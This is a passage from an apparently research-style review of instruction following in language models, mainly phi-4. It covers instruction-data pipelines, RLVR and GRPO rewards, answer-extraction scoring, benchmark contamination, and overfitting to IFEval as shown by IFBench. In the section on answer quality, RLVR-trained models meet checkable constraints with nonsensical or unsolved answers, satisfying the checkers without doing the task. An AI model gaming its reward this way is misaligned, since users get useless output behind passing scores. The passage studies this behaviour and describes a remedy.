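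Reasoning may have helped directly too, since a model that plans its answer can count words or check a rule before writing. Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues give one hand-picked example of the model describing Seattle using only words that begin with S, a task they say lies outside the training data. However, switching reasoning on and off in Qwen3 models changed IFEval scores by only a few points, so reasoning alone probably does not account for 21 points.

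Instruction data may also have entered the training set by accident. The team checked its training prompts against more than 20 benchmarks and removed those that overlapped, but IFEval was not one of those benchmarks. The set may therefore have included prompts like IFEval's, with answers from o3-mini, though there is no evidence that it did.

Fu and colleagues had found the opposite effect in s1-32B, which lost 23 points on IFEval after training on reasoning traces. The model it was trained from scored 81.0%, so its score had further to fall than phi-4's, and phi-4's training covered a wider range of tasks. Whichever difference mattered more, training on long reasoning traces can either improve or worsen instruction following.

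Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning is a version of Phi-4-Mini with extra mathematics training, which might have weakened its instruction following. The four stages of training raised its MATH-500 score from 71.8 to 94.6, but the results table in *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning* (2025) covers only AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA, none of which tests instruction following.

### How developers make instruction data

The usual method starts with an ordinary request, such as "explain how vaccines work". A program adds one or more verifiable constraints, for example that the answer must have four paragraphs and mention the word "memory" twice. One or more models then write answers, and short programs check whether each answer meets the constraints. Developers can use the answers that pass for SFT, or pair each one with an answer that failed for DPO. Reinforcement learning requires no stored answers, because the checking programs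 score the model's answers during training.

Filtering leaves mostly answers to easy prompts. When Pyatkin and colleagues gave five models prompts with up to five constraints each, the best, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, met every constraint only 26% of the time, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did so 6% of the time. Of the answers that passed, 54% were for prompts with one constraint and 2% were for prompts with five. The models also tended to succeed and fail on the same prompts, which left few pairs of good and bad answers for the hard prompts.

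Tulu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, was an early open recipe that used all three methods. The table shows the scores of its 8-billion-parameter model at each stage, then those of models that Pyatkin and colleagues later trained with RLVR to follow constraints. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers a model's answer to a reference answer on open-ended requests.

| Model | IFEval | GSM8K | MMLU | AlpacaEval |
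|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 after SFT | 72.8 | 76.2 | 65.9 | 12.4 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | 81.1 | 84.3 | 68.7 | 33.5 |
| Final Tulu 3, after its own RLVR | 82.4 | 87.6 | 68.2 | 34.5 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO, then RLVR for constraints | 92.2 | 83.2 | 66.4 | 21.3 |
| The same, with an added reward for quality | 86.1 | – | – | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base, then RLVR for constraints | 87.8 | 15.3 | 59.4 | 1.1 |

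Tulu 3's IFEval score rose by 8.3 points during DPO, while phi-4's fell by 3.2. Whether DPO helps presumably depends on what the preferred answers have in common. Tulu 3's RLVR stage, which covered mathematics as well as constraints, added only 1.3 points on IFEval.

### Rewarding met constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues took the Tulu 3 model after DPO and trained it much more intensively to follow constraints. They drew requests from Tulu 3's SFT data and appended up to five or six constraints to each, using a list of conflicts to avoid impossible combinations. The constraints came from IFEval's 25 types, with a wider range of values, and from 29 new types the team wrote. Most experiments used between 60,000 and 100,000 prompts, and a run took about a day on eight GPUs.

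For each prompt the model writes 16 answers, and the checkers score them. The reward for one answer to a prompt with $n$ constraints is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i \, m_i \, w_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the checker's verdict on constraint $i$, and $m_i$ and $w_i$ are a multiplier and a weight that let the developer make some constraints count for more. Suppose the request is for a beach packing list in under 60 words, with no commas, ending in "Have fun". Let $v_i$ be 1 for a met constraint and 0 for a broken one, and set every multiplier and weight to 1. A list that meets the word limit and has the right ending but contains a comma earns $1 + 0 + 1 = 2$.

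The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares the answers to the same prompt with one another. An answer's advantage is

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less so. If four packing lists earn 3, 2, 2 and 1, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation about 0.71. The advantages are then 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so the model moves towards the list that met all three constraints and away from the one that met only one. If all the answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt. Because partial success earns something, even a prompt whose constraints no answer fully meets can still teach the model.

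This training raised IFEval from 81.1% to 92.2%, far more than chance could explain. GRPO also beat DPO in a controlled comparison on the same prompts. Starting from the SFT model, DPO reached 76.9% on IFEval and GRPO reached 85.8%. Starting from the DPO model, they reached 79.7% and 89.7%, so another round of DPO brought little or no benefit.

In an ablation that tests this view almost directly, Pyatkin and colleagues removed one category of constraint at a time from the training data. IFEval scores fell most when they left out length limits or required keywords, and hardly changed when they left out letter case or output format. The starting model already met 94.2% of the format constraints but only 68.6% of the length constraints, so format training could add little. Leaving out a kind of instruction therefore seems to matter mainly when the model has not already learned to follow it elsewhere.

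### The cost in answer quality

Training the model to follow instructions also made it worse on some other benchmarks. GSM8K fell by 1.1 points, which is within the range of chance for a test of about 1,300 problems. MMLU fell by 2.3 points, which is probably a real loss because that test has about 14,000 questions. AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers, fell the most, from 33.5 to 21.3, even though the model had become better at meeting explicit constraints.

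Pyatkin and colleagues explain the problem with a request for a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear more than once. A usable recipe has to repeat words such as "the" and "cream", so a model must either break the rule or write a bad recipe. After RLVR, models tend to follow the rule and write a bad recipe. The checkers cannot discourage this because they don't test whether the recipe works.

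A real output from their training is more extreme. The prompt asked for the price cut that would maximise a flower shop's daily profit. It also required at least 972 words, several keywords, five uses of the word "interview" and at least six highlighted phrases. The model repeated the keywords in bold and did not solve the problem.

To measure the effect, the team had GPT-4.1 rate answers to the IFEval prompts without showing it the constraints. It rated the original model's answers above those of the RLVR model. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the RLVR model, since an answer that correctly follows an odd rule looks strange when the rule is hidden. AlpacaEval avoids that flaw because its prompts are mostly ordinary requests without such rules. The 12-point fall there means that the habit carried over to prompts where it served no purpose, or that the model lost some of what it had learned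 from DPO about good answers.

The remedy was to reward quality as well. A separate reward model, trained to predict which answers people or judges prefer, gives each answer a score $S$. If $V$ is the reward from the checkers, the final reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7,\\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7,\\ V & \text{if } V \le 0. \end{cases}$$

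The threshold of 7 is roughly the average score. In the packing-list example, a nonsensical list that meets all three constraints would earn 2.5, while a sensible one that meets two would earn 3. The model therefore no longer gains by writing nonsense to meet one more constraint.

With this reward, IFEval reached 86.1% and AlpacaEval 31.6. The model kept 5 of the 11 points it had gained on IFEval and avoided most of the loss on AlpacaEval. Training length may explain some of the difference, since this run lasted 1,100 steps and a typical run lasts 2,000. But one change to the reward greatly reduced the conflict between the two benchmarks, so the conflict was due in large part to what the original reward left out.

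The last row of the table shows the opposite result from phi-4, which became good at science questions without learning to meet constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues applied the same training to a Qwen 2.5 base model without SFT or DPO. It met the constraints in 87.8% of IFEval prompts but solved only 15.3% of GSM8K problems. They attribute its low scores on tests other than IFEval to the missing post-training. Even so, a 7-billion-parameter model can learn to meet constraints without becoming a competent assistant.

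### Training for both at once

Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Trade-off*, tried to improve instruction following in reasoning models without losing reasoning ability or relying on a stronger model. Their training set mixed requests that included constraints with 4,501 mathematics problems and 1,929 science questions. Correct answers to the mathematics and science questions earned a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0, so training rewarded the model for reasoning correctly as well as for following instructions.

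The constraints included 23 types that a program can check and 25 that it cannot, such as playing a role or imitating an author's style. For the second group the team needed a judge, and it trained one on the reasoning model's own output. It started from 3,000 requests and added constraints one at a time, up to five. Let $o_k$ be the model's answer when the request has $k$ constraints, and $c_k$ the constraint added last. The answer $o_k$ probably satisfies $c_k$, because the request asked for it, while $o_{k-1}$ probably does not. These pairs give labels without human or outside help. If the judge puts the probability that $c_k$ is satisfied at $p_k$ for $o_k$ and at $q_k$ for $o_{k-1}$, training minimises

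$$L = -\sum_{k} \log\big(p_k\,(1-q_k)\big),$$

which is lowest when $p_k$ is near 1 and $q_k$ is near 0.

For example, an answer to "describe a harbour in the voice of a retired sailor" is a positive case for the sailor constraint, and an answer to "describe a harbour" is a negative one. On a small set of answers that people had ranked, the judge's rankings matched theirs less well than those of the 32-billion-parameter QwQ did, but the judge took 0.3 seconds per group of answers, compared with 35.7 seconds for QwQ.

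The reward during reinforcement learning is the average score across constraints. The checker scores each verifiable constraint 0 or 1, and the judge's probability is the score for each of the others. An answer that passes one check, fails another and gets 0.8 from the judge on a third constraint gets a reward of $(1 + 0 + 0.8)/3 = 0.6$. Training also used shorter versions of each request, with one, two, three or four constraints. Without the shorter versions, the 7-billion-parameter distilled model reached 67.7% on IFEval instead of 71.7%.

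The table gives scores before and after reinforcement learning. The IFEval column gives the loose prompt-level score, and the last column averages six tests of reasoning and knowledge, including GPQA and two years of AIME.

| Model | IFEval | FollowBench hard rate | Reasoning average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 42.3 → 58.8 | 22.7 → 26.4 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.7 → 71.7 | 41.7 → 49.1 | 52.0 → 52.0 |
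| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after reasoning SFT | 72.3 → 83.9 | 49.4 → 52.7 | 34.9 → 35.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.7 → 87.1 | 60.4 → 63.8 | – |

IFEval rose by 7 to 17 points, and the reasoning averages did not fall. The distilled 7-billion-parameter model dropped from 51.2 to 49.9 on AIME 2024 and from 38.7 to 36.0 on AIME 2025, while other scores in its average rose. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so these drops may be chance, but Fu and colleagues would expect this kind of loss.

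The third model's results are less favourable. It started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had a FollowBench hard rate of 55.1%. SFT on reasoning lowered this to 49.4%, and reinforcement learning raised it only to 52.7%. On IFEval, however, the final model scored 10 points higher than the original.

These results support the omission view in one respect. The distilled models had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's traces but were poor at following instructions, and they improved without a better teacher or any known loss of reasoning. They had lacked training that required them to attend to constraints. But Ren and colleagues included the mathematics and science problems to preserve reasoning, and their main ablations do not remove them. The experiment therefore shows that training on constraints and these problems together can improve instruction following while preserving reasoning, but it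 leaves open how much reasoning ability a model would lose if it trained on constraints alone.

### Coverage and quality

If the problem is missing instructions, a smaller and better training set could make it worse. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* found this pattern in April 2026. It compared SFT on two full datasets of model-written answers, Alpaca-GPT4 and WizardLM, with SFT on the best 10% of each, as chosen by five methods. The paper's new method favours examples that, when placed in a model's prompt, make related requests easier for the model.

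Training Llama 3.1 8B on the new method's subset of Alpaca-GPT4 instead of the full dataset raised MMLU from 61.8 to 63.5 and GSM8K from 47.5 to 55.2, but lowered the average of the four IFEval scores from 48.8 to 42.4. The full dataset also gave the best IFEval score in the other three combinations of model and dataset, by smaller margins. The paper concludes that instruction following depends more on sufficient coverage than on the quality of the examples.

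Poor coverage of constraints is a plausible explanation, since each kind may need its own examples, and a method that picks generally helpful answers would not favor the only three examples that ban commas. But the subsets had a tenth as many examples as the full sets, and every model trained for three passes through its data, so models trained on the full sets also got about ten times as much training. The paper mentions "scale" as well as coverage. Training on a random 10% would have shown how much of the loss came from size alone, and training on a 10% subset chosen to include every kind of constraint would have tested coverage.

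The results suggest that varying the subject matter does not improve instruction following. Two of the five methods explicitly reject examples too similar to ones already chosen. One of them, DEITA, scored lower on IFEval in all four comparisons than a method that picks examples by difficulty alone. A dataset can cover hundreds of topics and still contain few explicit constraints, and this may have been true of Phi-4's varied data.

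### What the omission view leaves unexplained

If further training fixes a model's weakness, that is weak evidence about what caused it. Pyatkin and colleagues used RLVR to train models to follow constraints, and this raised the IFEval score of every finished model they tried, including Tulu 3 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers had already trained them for instruction following. It would probably raise phi-4's score too, whether phi-4 had simply missed instruction-following training or uniform synthetic text had damaged it.

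The result of Chen and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter experiment is harder to explain by missing instructions. Both versions of the model had the same SFT, but the one with synthetic text in its pretraining data did worse on FollowBench. If the difference is real, something before post-training affected how much the model learned from the instructions it was trained on.

The view must also be broadened to explain why models lose the ability to follow instructions. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct followed instructions well, but it got worse at this when further training on reasoning traces turned it into s1-32B. Its original training data included instructions, but the later data apparently did not. A model may therefore need to practice an ability at every stage of training to keep it. This broader view is consistent with the evidence that reasoning training can weaken instruction following. If it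 is right, the loss is not inevitable, and putting constraints into the reasoning data would prevent it.

The view also doesn't specify how much instruction data is enough. Phi-4-reasoning improved by 21 points, although no instruction data was described for it, while Tulu 3 already had such data and gained another 11 points when more was added. After that training, Tulu 3 met 92.2% of IFEval's prompts but only 44.6% of those in IFBench, a newer test with unfamiliar constraints, so at least part of what it learned was specific to the constraints it was trained on.

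## How the scoring of academic benchmarks hides or reveals the gap

Many academic benchmark scores depend both on what a model knows or can work out and on whether it gives its answer in a form that the test program accepts. The explanations for the gap leave out the effect of answer format. A model that ignores instructions could lose marks on mathematics or science too, and how many it loses depends on the scoring method.

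### Three ways to score an answer

Log-likelihood scoring requires no writing. The test program gives the model a question $q$, computes how probable each option $o_k$ is as a continuation, and takes the most probable option as the model's answer:

$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_k \sum_{t} \log p(o_{k,t} \mid q, o_{k,1}, \dots, o_{k,t-1}),$$

where $o_{k,t}$ is token $t$ of option $k$. A model that would have replied with a rambling essay can still get full marks.

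In few-shot prompting, the prompt includes a few solved examples before the real question. The model writes its own answer but can copy the examples' layout, so it doesn't need to follow an instruction about format.

In zero-shot generation, the model receives no examples, only the question and an instruction, such as to end its response with "Final answer: X". A program then searches the response for that phrase, usually with a regular expression (a text pattern), and compares what follows with the reference answer. The score therefore depends on both knowledge and instruction following.

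Abdin and colleagues used all three methods for phi-4. They scored the base model by log-likelihood on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, a science test. For the other tests, they gave it solved examples to help it keep to the answer format: one for TriviaQA, three for the programming test MBPP, four for MATH and eight for GSM8K. The ablations on data mixes used the same methods, so they were unlikely to reveal failures to follow instructions, even indirectly. They tested the finished model mostly with simple-evals, OpenAI's public framework, which fixes the prompts and extraction rules and gives no solved examples.

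### What a missed format costs

Suppose a model favours the right option on 80% of questions. By log-likelihood it scores 80%. If it has to write its answers and obeys the required format 90% of the time, strict extraction gives

$$0.80 \times 0.90 = 0.72,$$

or 72%. This assumes that the model is equally likely to miss the format on questions it gets right and on those it gets wrong. If it missed the format only on questions it would have got wrong anyway, it would still score 80%, and if only on those it knew, 70%. Format can also change rankings. A second model that knows 75% of the answers and obeys the format 99% of the time would score 74% and overtake the first.

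The example also assumes that log-likelihood captures everything a model knows. Log-likelihood scoring takes format out of the score, but it often understates what instruction-tuned models can do, sometimes badly. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard et al., 2026) tested 36 such models on 15 academic benchmarks. Their average MMLU score was 39.9 by log-likelihood and 62.0 when they could reason before writing an answer. Reasoning explains little of this difference, because models told to write only the answer still averaged 59.4.

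A strict format can also stop a model from finding the answer. On GSM8K, the average score fell from 73.6 to 43.1 when the instructions left no room for intermediate steps.

### Phi-4 and the benchmarks' formats

In Microsoft's main results for phi-4, Llama-3.3-70B probably lost marks because of formatting. It scored 66.3 on MATH and 78.9 on HumanEval under simple-evals, while Meta, its developer, reports 77 and 88. Abdin and colleagues suggest that the framework's strict format may be responsible, because Llama models have particular trouble with it. If format explained the whole difference on MATH, Llama would have lost credit for about one in seven of its right answers. Yet Llama has the highest IFEval score in the same table, 89.3% compared with 63.0% for phi-4, so following a benchmark's format is evidently a different skill from following instructions in general.

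Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues asked models to end their responses with "Final answer:" followed by the result. Their program failed to find an answer in 3.2% of phi-4's responses on MATH and in none on GSM8K. It failed on 92.1% of the MATH responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

The team also had a judge model mark every response for correctness, whatever its format. On a sample of 3,212 responses, the judge agreed with people 97.5% of the time. The table shows how often the program found no answer and how many points each model lost under strict scoring compared with the judge's marks.

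| Model | No answer found, GPQA (%) | No answer found, MATH (%) | Points lost, MMLU | Points lost, DROP | Points lost, SQuAD v2 | Points lost, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 0.9 | 3.2 | 12.3 | 32.0 | 45.5 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.4 | 6.1 | 21.6 | 19.9 | 31.1 | 28.3 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 16.5 | 23.4 | 5.7 | 30.7 | 36.3 | 37.9 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 4.9 | 9.4 | 0.0 | 31.8 | 29.5 | 29.9 |
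| Llama-3 70B | 7.4 | 92.1 | 0.6 | 17.0 | 27.8 | 73.1 |

Some missing answers on hard problems may have been unfinished ones, because the team cut off every response at 2,048 tokens.

Phi-4's low failure rates are weaker evidence of instruction following than they seem. The only format requirement was a short instruction about how to state a result, and phi-4 had trained on many step-by-step solutions, which normally end with a stated result. IFEval's 25 types of constraint are much more varied, and training on worked solutions gives no practice at most of them.

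Phi-4 also lost many points after the program had found its answer. On MMLU, the model had to give the letter of the correct choice, and phi-4 lost 12.3 points although the program found an answer almost every time. Phi-4 may have written out the option as well as the letter. On SQuAD v2, the model had to copy the answer word for word from a passage. Phi-4 lost 45.5 points there, more than any of the other 35 models. The team says that such losses often come from wordy answers, which fits Microsoft's admission that phi-4 can be long-winded.

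Points lost to strict scoring are a poor measure of instruction following, although phi-4's losses on MMLU look like a result of its weakness in that area. Qwen3-14B lost more points than phi-4 on MMLU, even though it does much better on IFEval. The two models lost the same amount on MATH, where the rule for comparing answers caused at least part of the loss. In one example, the rule marked a Falcon-3 model's answer of 45 as wrong because the model had put a box around the number.

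These results also bear on phi-4's low score on DROP, which Abdin and colleagues call "reductive". Strict matching lowered phi-4's score on that test by 12 points more than it lowered Qwen3-14B's. A difference that large would be enough to explain why phi-4 scored 10 points below Qwen 2.5 14B in Microsoft's results, although simple-evals uses a different matching rule and Qwen3 is a later model. Microsoft may well be right that phi-4 understands the passages better than its score implies, but giving a paragraph when asked for an exact phrase is still a failure to follow instructions.

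### Forgiving rules

Some rules for extracting answers are lenient, which hides failures to follow the required format. The usual program for MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options, first looks for the phrase "answer is" followed by a letter. According to *ABCD* (2026), if that fails, it accepts a stray letter from A to J elsewhere in the response. A model that ignored the format can therefore still get the mark. It can also get one by accident, since the "I" in a response that ends "so I am not sure" can be taken as option I.

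Small differences in scoring rules can change a model's score even when its answers are correct. MGSM, one of the tests in phi-4's main table, consists of school mathematics problems in several languages. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a public MGSM scoring program that treats every full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros that follow. A German answer of "1.000", meaning one thousand, would become 1.

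*Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) found that different rules can extract different answers, or none, from the same response. It proposes showing the model its own response and having it restate the final answer, which improved both scores and agreement with people. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) compared pattern matching and a model judge with human marking of 1,200 answers, and chose the model judge.

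Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues offer an alternative that needs less compute, a 210-million-parameter model they trained to compare a response with the reference answer. It matched their correctness labels 93.7% of the time on MATH, compared with 73.3% for the strict rule. Methods like these measure knowledge and reasoning more accurately. But as they spread, academic scores will show less about whether a model follows instructions, and a developer who looks only at those scores will be less likely to notice a weakness like phi-4's.

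### What an average conceals

Averaging benchmark scores can hide the gap even when the benchmarks include an instruction-following test. The first column below is the unweighted mean of the scores on the twelve public benchmarks in phi-4's main table.

| Model | Mean of all twelve | Mean without IFEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 66.9 | 67.2 | 63.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 64.9 | 63.6 | 78.7 |
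| GPT-4o-mini | 67.3 | 66.1 | 80.0 |

Phi-4 leads Qwen 2.5 14B by 2 points on the average of twelve benchmarks despite trailing by 15.7 on IFEval, because a deficit on one benchmark lowers the average by only a twelfth of its size. Phi-4's IFEval score could have been as low as 39.6% before the two models tied. GPT-4o-mini has almost the same average as phi-4 but scores 17 points higher on IFEval and 15 points lower on GPQA, so the average wouldn't help someone choose between them for filling in forms or answering science questions.

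The choice of tests also determines how much each skill counts toward the average. HumanEval+ consists of HumanEval's problems with more test cases, so an average that includes both counts the same programming skill twice. MMLU-Pro overlaps with MMLU in a similar way. IFEval is the only one of the twelve tests devoted to following explicit constraints.

Counting wins hides the gap even more, because it ignores the size of each difference. Phi-4 beats the Qwen model on nine of twelve benchmarks, but its one-point lead on MGSM counts as much as its large deficit on IFEval.

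### Test questions in new words

Synthetic data may also raise academic scores by making the test familiar. This would widen the apparent gap without any difference in obedience.

Synthetic training data can contain reworded test questions. Abdin and colleagues note that the questions in benchmarks such as MMLU often come from the web, so web pages used as seeds for synthetic data may contain them. A model that turns such a page into exercises can reproduce a test question in different words. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that removing exact copies does not end contamination, since distilled or synthetic text may still hint at the answer.

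Synthetic data can also imitate a test without containing any of its questions, as phi-1's exercises did with HumanEval and Olmo 3's generated problems did with MATH. A model trained on questions in a test's style will probably do better on that test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues called a related effect "training on the test task" in 2024.

Researchers disagree about whether rewording counts as contamination. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) says this is because it is hard to tell whether a model is remembering an answer or working it out.

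In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for reworded test questions in a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining text and all of its post-training data. They counted a training example as a duplicate if it posed the same task as a test question, posed a more general task, or supplied the key idea for solving the question. Every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the competitive programming problems in CodeForces.

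The definition of a duplicate is broad. One of the MBPP duplicates was a function for flattening a nested list, an exercise so common that any programming corpus would be expected to include it. Even so, the standard filters removed few of the duplicates. The best single method removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the methods combined removed 10.9%. For MBPP, all the methods combined removed 0.6%.

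The team then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves of the test. The model had therefore learned something about this kind of question, not just memorised answers. Fine-tuning on the most similar text that did not duplicate a question brought no clear gain.

Accuracy did not rise on TrueDetective, a related test, which the team takes as a sign of shallow learning. This is weak evidence, because Olmo 3 did little better than chance on TrueDetective to begin with. The reworded questions also came with worked reasoning from a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and better teacher models produced larger gains, so part of the improvement may have come from learning to reason.

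In a further experiment, meant to use a realistic amount of contamination, the team replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with rewordings of 125 MuSR questions, four for each. After ten passes through the data, three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen MuSR questions than the same models trained on clean data.

The share of duplicates used may be too high, however. The team estimated it from MBPP, whose simple tasks resemble many other problems, and found no natural duplicates of MuSR. The effect also varied by test. Training on reworded ZebraLogic puzzles did not help, while training on reworded MBPP problems also raised the HumanEval score from 55.3 to 67.0, which looks more like a real gain in programming.

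There is little direct evidence that synthetic pretraining text spreads contamination. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* searched its rewritten web pages for any run of ten words that also appeared in a test question. It flagged at most 0.057% of documents and concluded that contamination was negligible. But rewriting removes shared wording, so this search can't rule out reworded questions. Spiesberger and colleagues expect rewording to be more common in closed training sets than in Olmo 3's, because developers now rewrite text on purpose and at scale.

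### Phi-4's filter

Abdin and colleagues filtered phi-4's training data against 20 benchmarks. Their program removed any training text that shared a run of 13 words with a test question, apart from stock phrases such as "a true b false". It then looked for shared runs of seven words and computed

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{seven-word runs in common}}{\min(\text{runs in the training text}, \text{runs in the test question})}.$$

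Text above a set threshold also counted as contaminated.

In one published example, a heavier man replaces a 53-kilogram rower in a boat crew. In the training problem, the solver is given the rise in the crew's average weight and must find the number of rowers. The test question is reversed, so the solver is given the number of rowers and must find the new man's weight. The filter caught the match because the two problems share a 13-word run and have an overlap of 0.39. It would probably have missed a version that a model had rewritten about porters and sacks, even though the mathematics would be the same. The team acknowledges that such filters do not reliably catch rephrasing, which leaves "some uncertainty about the true extent of generalization".

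The list of 20 benchmarks offers a rough check on whether copied test questions produced phi-4's lead over Qwen 2.5 14B. It omits DROP, SimpleQA, IFEval, MGSM and LiveBench, so the team apparently did not filter for these five. If copied questions had produced the lead, it should be largest on those tests, but phi-4 scores below Qwen on the first three and only one point above it on the other two. All of phi-4's larger leads are on benchmarks the team filtered for, or on HumanEval+, which shares HumanEval's problems. This is evidence against copied questions as the cause, but not against reworded questions or synthetic data that imitated the tests the developers cared about most.

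More thorough screening is possible, at least for small datasets. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items by meaning as well as wording. The same check on Phi-4's synthetic text, about 400 billion tokens, would have taken far more computation.

### The November 2024 AMC test

The team's best reply to the charge of contamination was to test phi-4 on the November 2024 AMC-10 and AMC-12, whose questions did not exist when the team collected the training data. More than 150,000 students take these American school mathematics contests each year. The November tests came in four versions of 25 multiple-choice questions each, with 78 different questions in total. A right answer earns 6 points, a blank 1.5 and a wrong answer nothing, for a maximum of 150.

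Abdin and colleagues report that phi-4 beat models of similar size and several much larger ones. All three final candidates for the release averaged more than 89 points, equivalent to about 15 right answers out of 25 with no blanks. The team had seen the other two candidates' scores before choosing which model to release, but says it chose on other grounds. QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that reasons at length, averaged 124.5 but used about four times as many tokens as phi-4.

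Phi-4 cannot have trained on these questions, even in paraphrase, so its mathematical ability does not come only from leaked answers. The result is weaker evidence against imitation, because AMC questions are close in style to those in MATH. Spiesberger and colleagues found that practice on one set of MuSR questions also raised scores on unseen ones, and Phi-4 could have gained in the same way from large amounts of contest-style practice. The difference between skill at contest problems and general mathematical reasoning hardly matters to someone who wants contest problems solved, but it does matter if the MATH score is meant to represent the latter.

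The sample is also small, at 78 questions, so the average has a standard error of up to about 8 points out of 150, although comparisons between models on the same questions are more precise. The contests cover only mathematics, and the team ran no equivalent test for science or programming.

Phi-4 outscored its teacher, GPT-4o, on GPQA and MATH, but trailed it by 16 points on PhiBench, Microsoft's internal test, whose questions were also original. This suggests that phi-4's advantage over GPT-4o was limited to certain kinds of questions. It does not prove that the public scores were inflated, because PhiBench tests additional skills, such as debugging and finding errors in proofs.

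The models often failed to box their final answers on this exam, so the team had GPT-4o read each solution and identify the chosen option. Strict scoring would have measured instruction following along with mathematical ability, and would have lowered every model's published average. If familiarity with the tests inflated phi-4's academic scores, its true lead over Qwen 2.5 14B in mathematics and science is smaller than it appears, but its deficit on IFEval is unchanged.

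## Whether instruction-following scores carry over to new instructions

Training a model on questions like those in a test can raise its instruction-following score, just as it can raise a mathematics score. IFEval is especially vulnerable to this because developers can generate examples of its 25 constraint types at will. Phi-4-Mini's score of 70.1%, for example, could mean that the model got better at following explicit constraints in general, or only at following these 25 types. Tests published since mid-2025 suggest that some of the skill carries over to new constraints, but less than IFEval scores imply.

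### How IFEval became a training target

Developers soon began training models on IFEval's constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues cite the 2024 report on Nemotron-4 340B, a large model that Nvidia trained on generated requests combined with constraints from IFEval's list. By 2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters were scoring above 80% on IFEval.

In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained models for finance research on text published before a given date. To teach their 4-billion-parameter model to follow instructions, they used up to 270,000 examples from a public dataset, "ifeval-like-data". The model averaged only 31.3% on IFEval, so training on similar examples doesn't guarantee a high score, at least for a model that was already weaker than others of its size.

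### IFBench

Pyatkin and colleagues released IFBench in July 2025 to test models on constraints they had not been trained on. A program can check each of its 58 new constraints, but many are hard to meet. One requires the response to contain two declarative sentences for every question. Others set a minimum number of different conjunctions or people's names, or require the model to copy part of the prompt. Some came from people who use language models, and the team wrote the rest to cover basic skills such as counting.

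The team attached one or two constraints to each of 300 real user requests from an unreleased part of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. People checked every pairing to avoid mismatches, such as a constraint about code on a request for a summary. In the single-turn form, the request and the constraint arrive together. In the multi-turn form, the model is given a request and a finished answer, and must rewrite the answer to meet a constraint.

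The finished Tulu 3 8B scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. The table shows how several models scored before and after the team used RLVR to train them to follow constraints. This training included none of IFBench's constraint types. Base models have no scores from before the training because they lack a chat format.

| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
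|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, after DPO | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2, instruction-tuned | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | – | 88.2 | – | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | – | 87.8 | – | 53.7 |
| OLMo 2 base | – | 70.4 | – | 46.6 |

The paper's introduction gives Tulu 3's IFBench score after training as 45.9%, but its results tables give 44.6% and list 45.9% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

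Some of the skill clearly carried over. Tulu 3's IFBench score rose by 19.1 points, with an unpaired standard error of about 3.8. However, the same team wrote the training and test constraints, and designed both to cover skills such as counting and copying. The gain might have been smaller on constraints from an unrelated source.

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval. The gap between IFEval and IFBench scores is weak evidence for this, because the team also chose IFBench's constraints to be challenging, so a model trained on neither set of constraints would probably score lower on IFBench too. Large models show a similar gap. *STAIF* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 scores 87.8% on IFEval and 38.7% on IFBench with strict prompt-level scoring. It also reports that an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model trained for the paper averaged 52.7% on IFBench, above Gemini 2.5's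 46.4%, although both averaged about 92% on IFEval.

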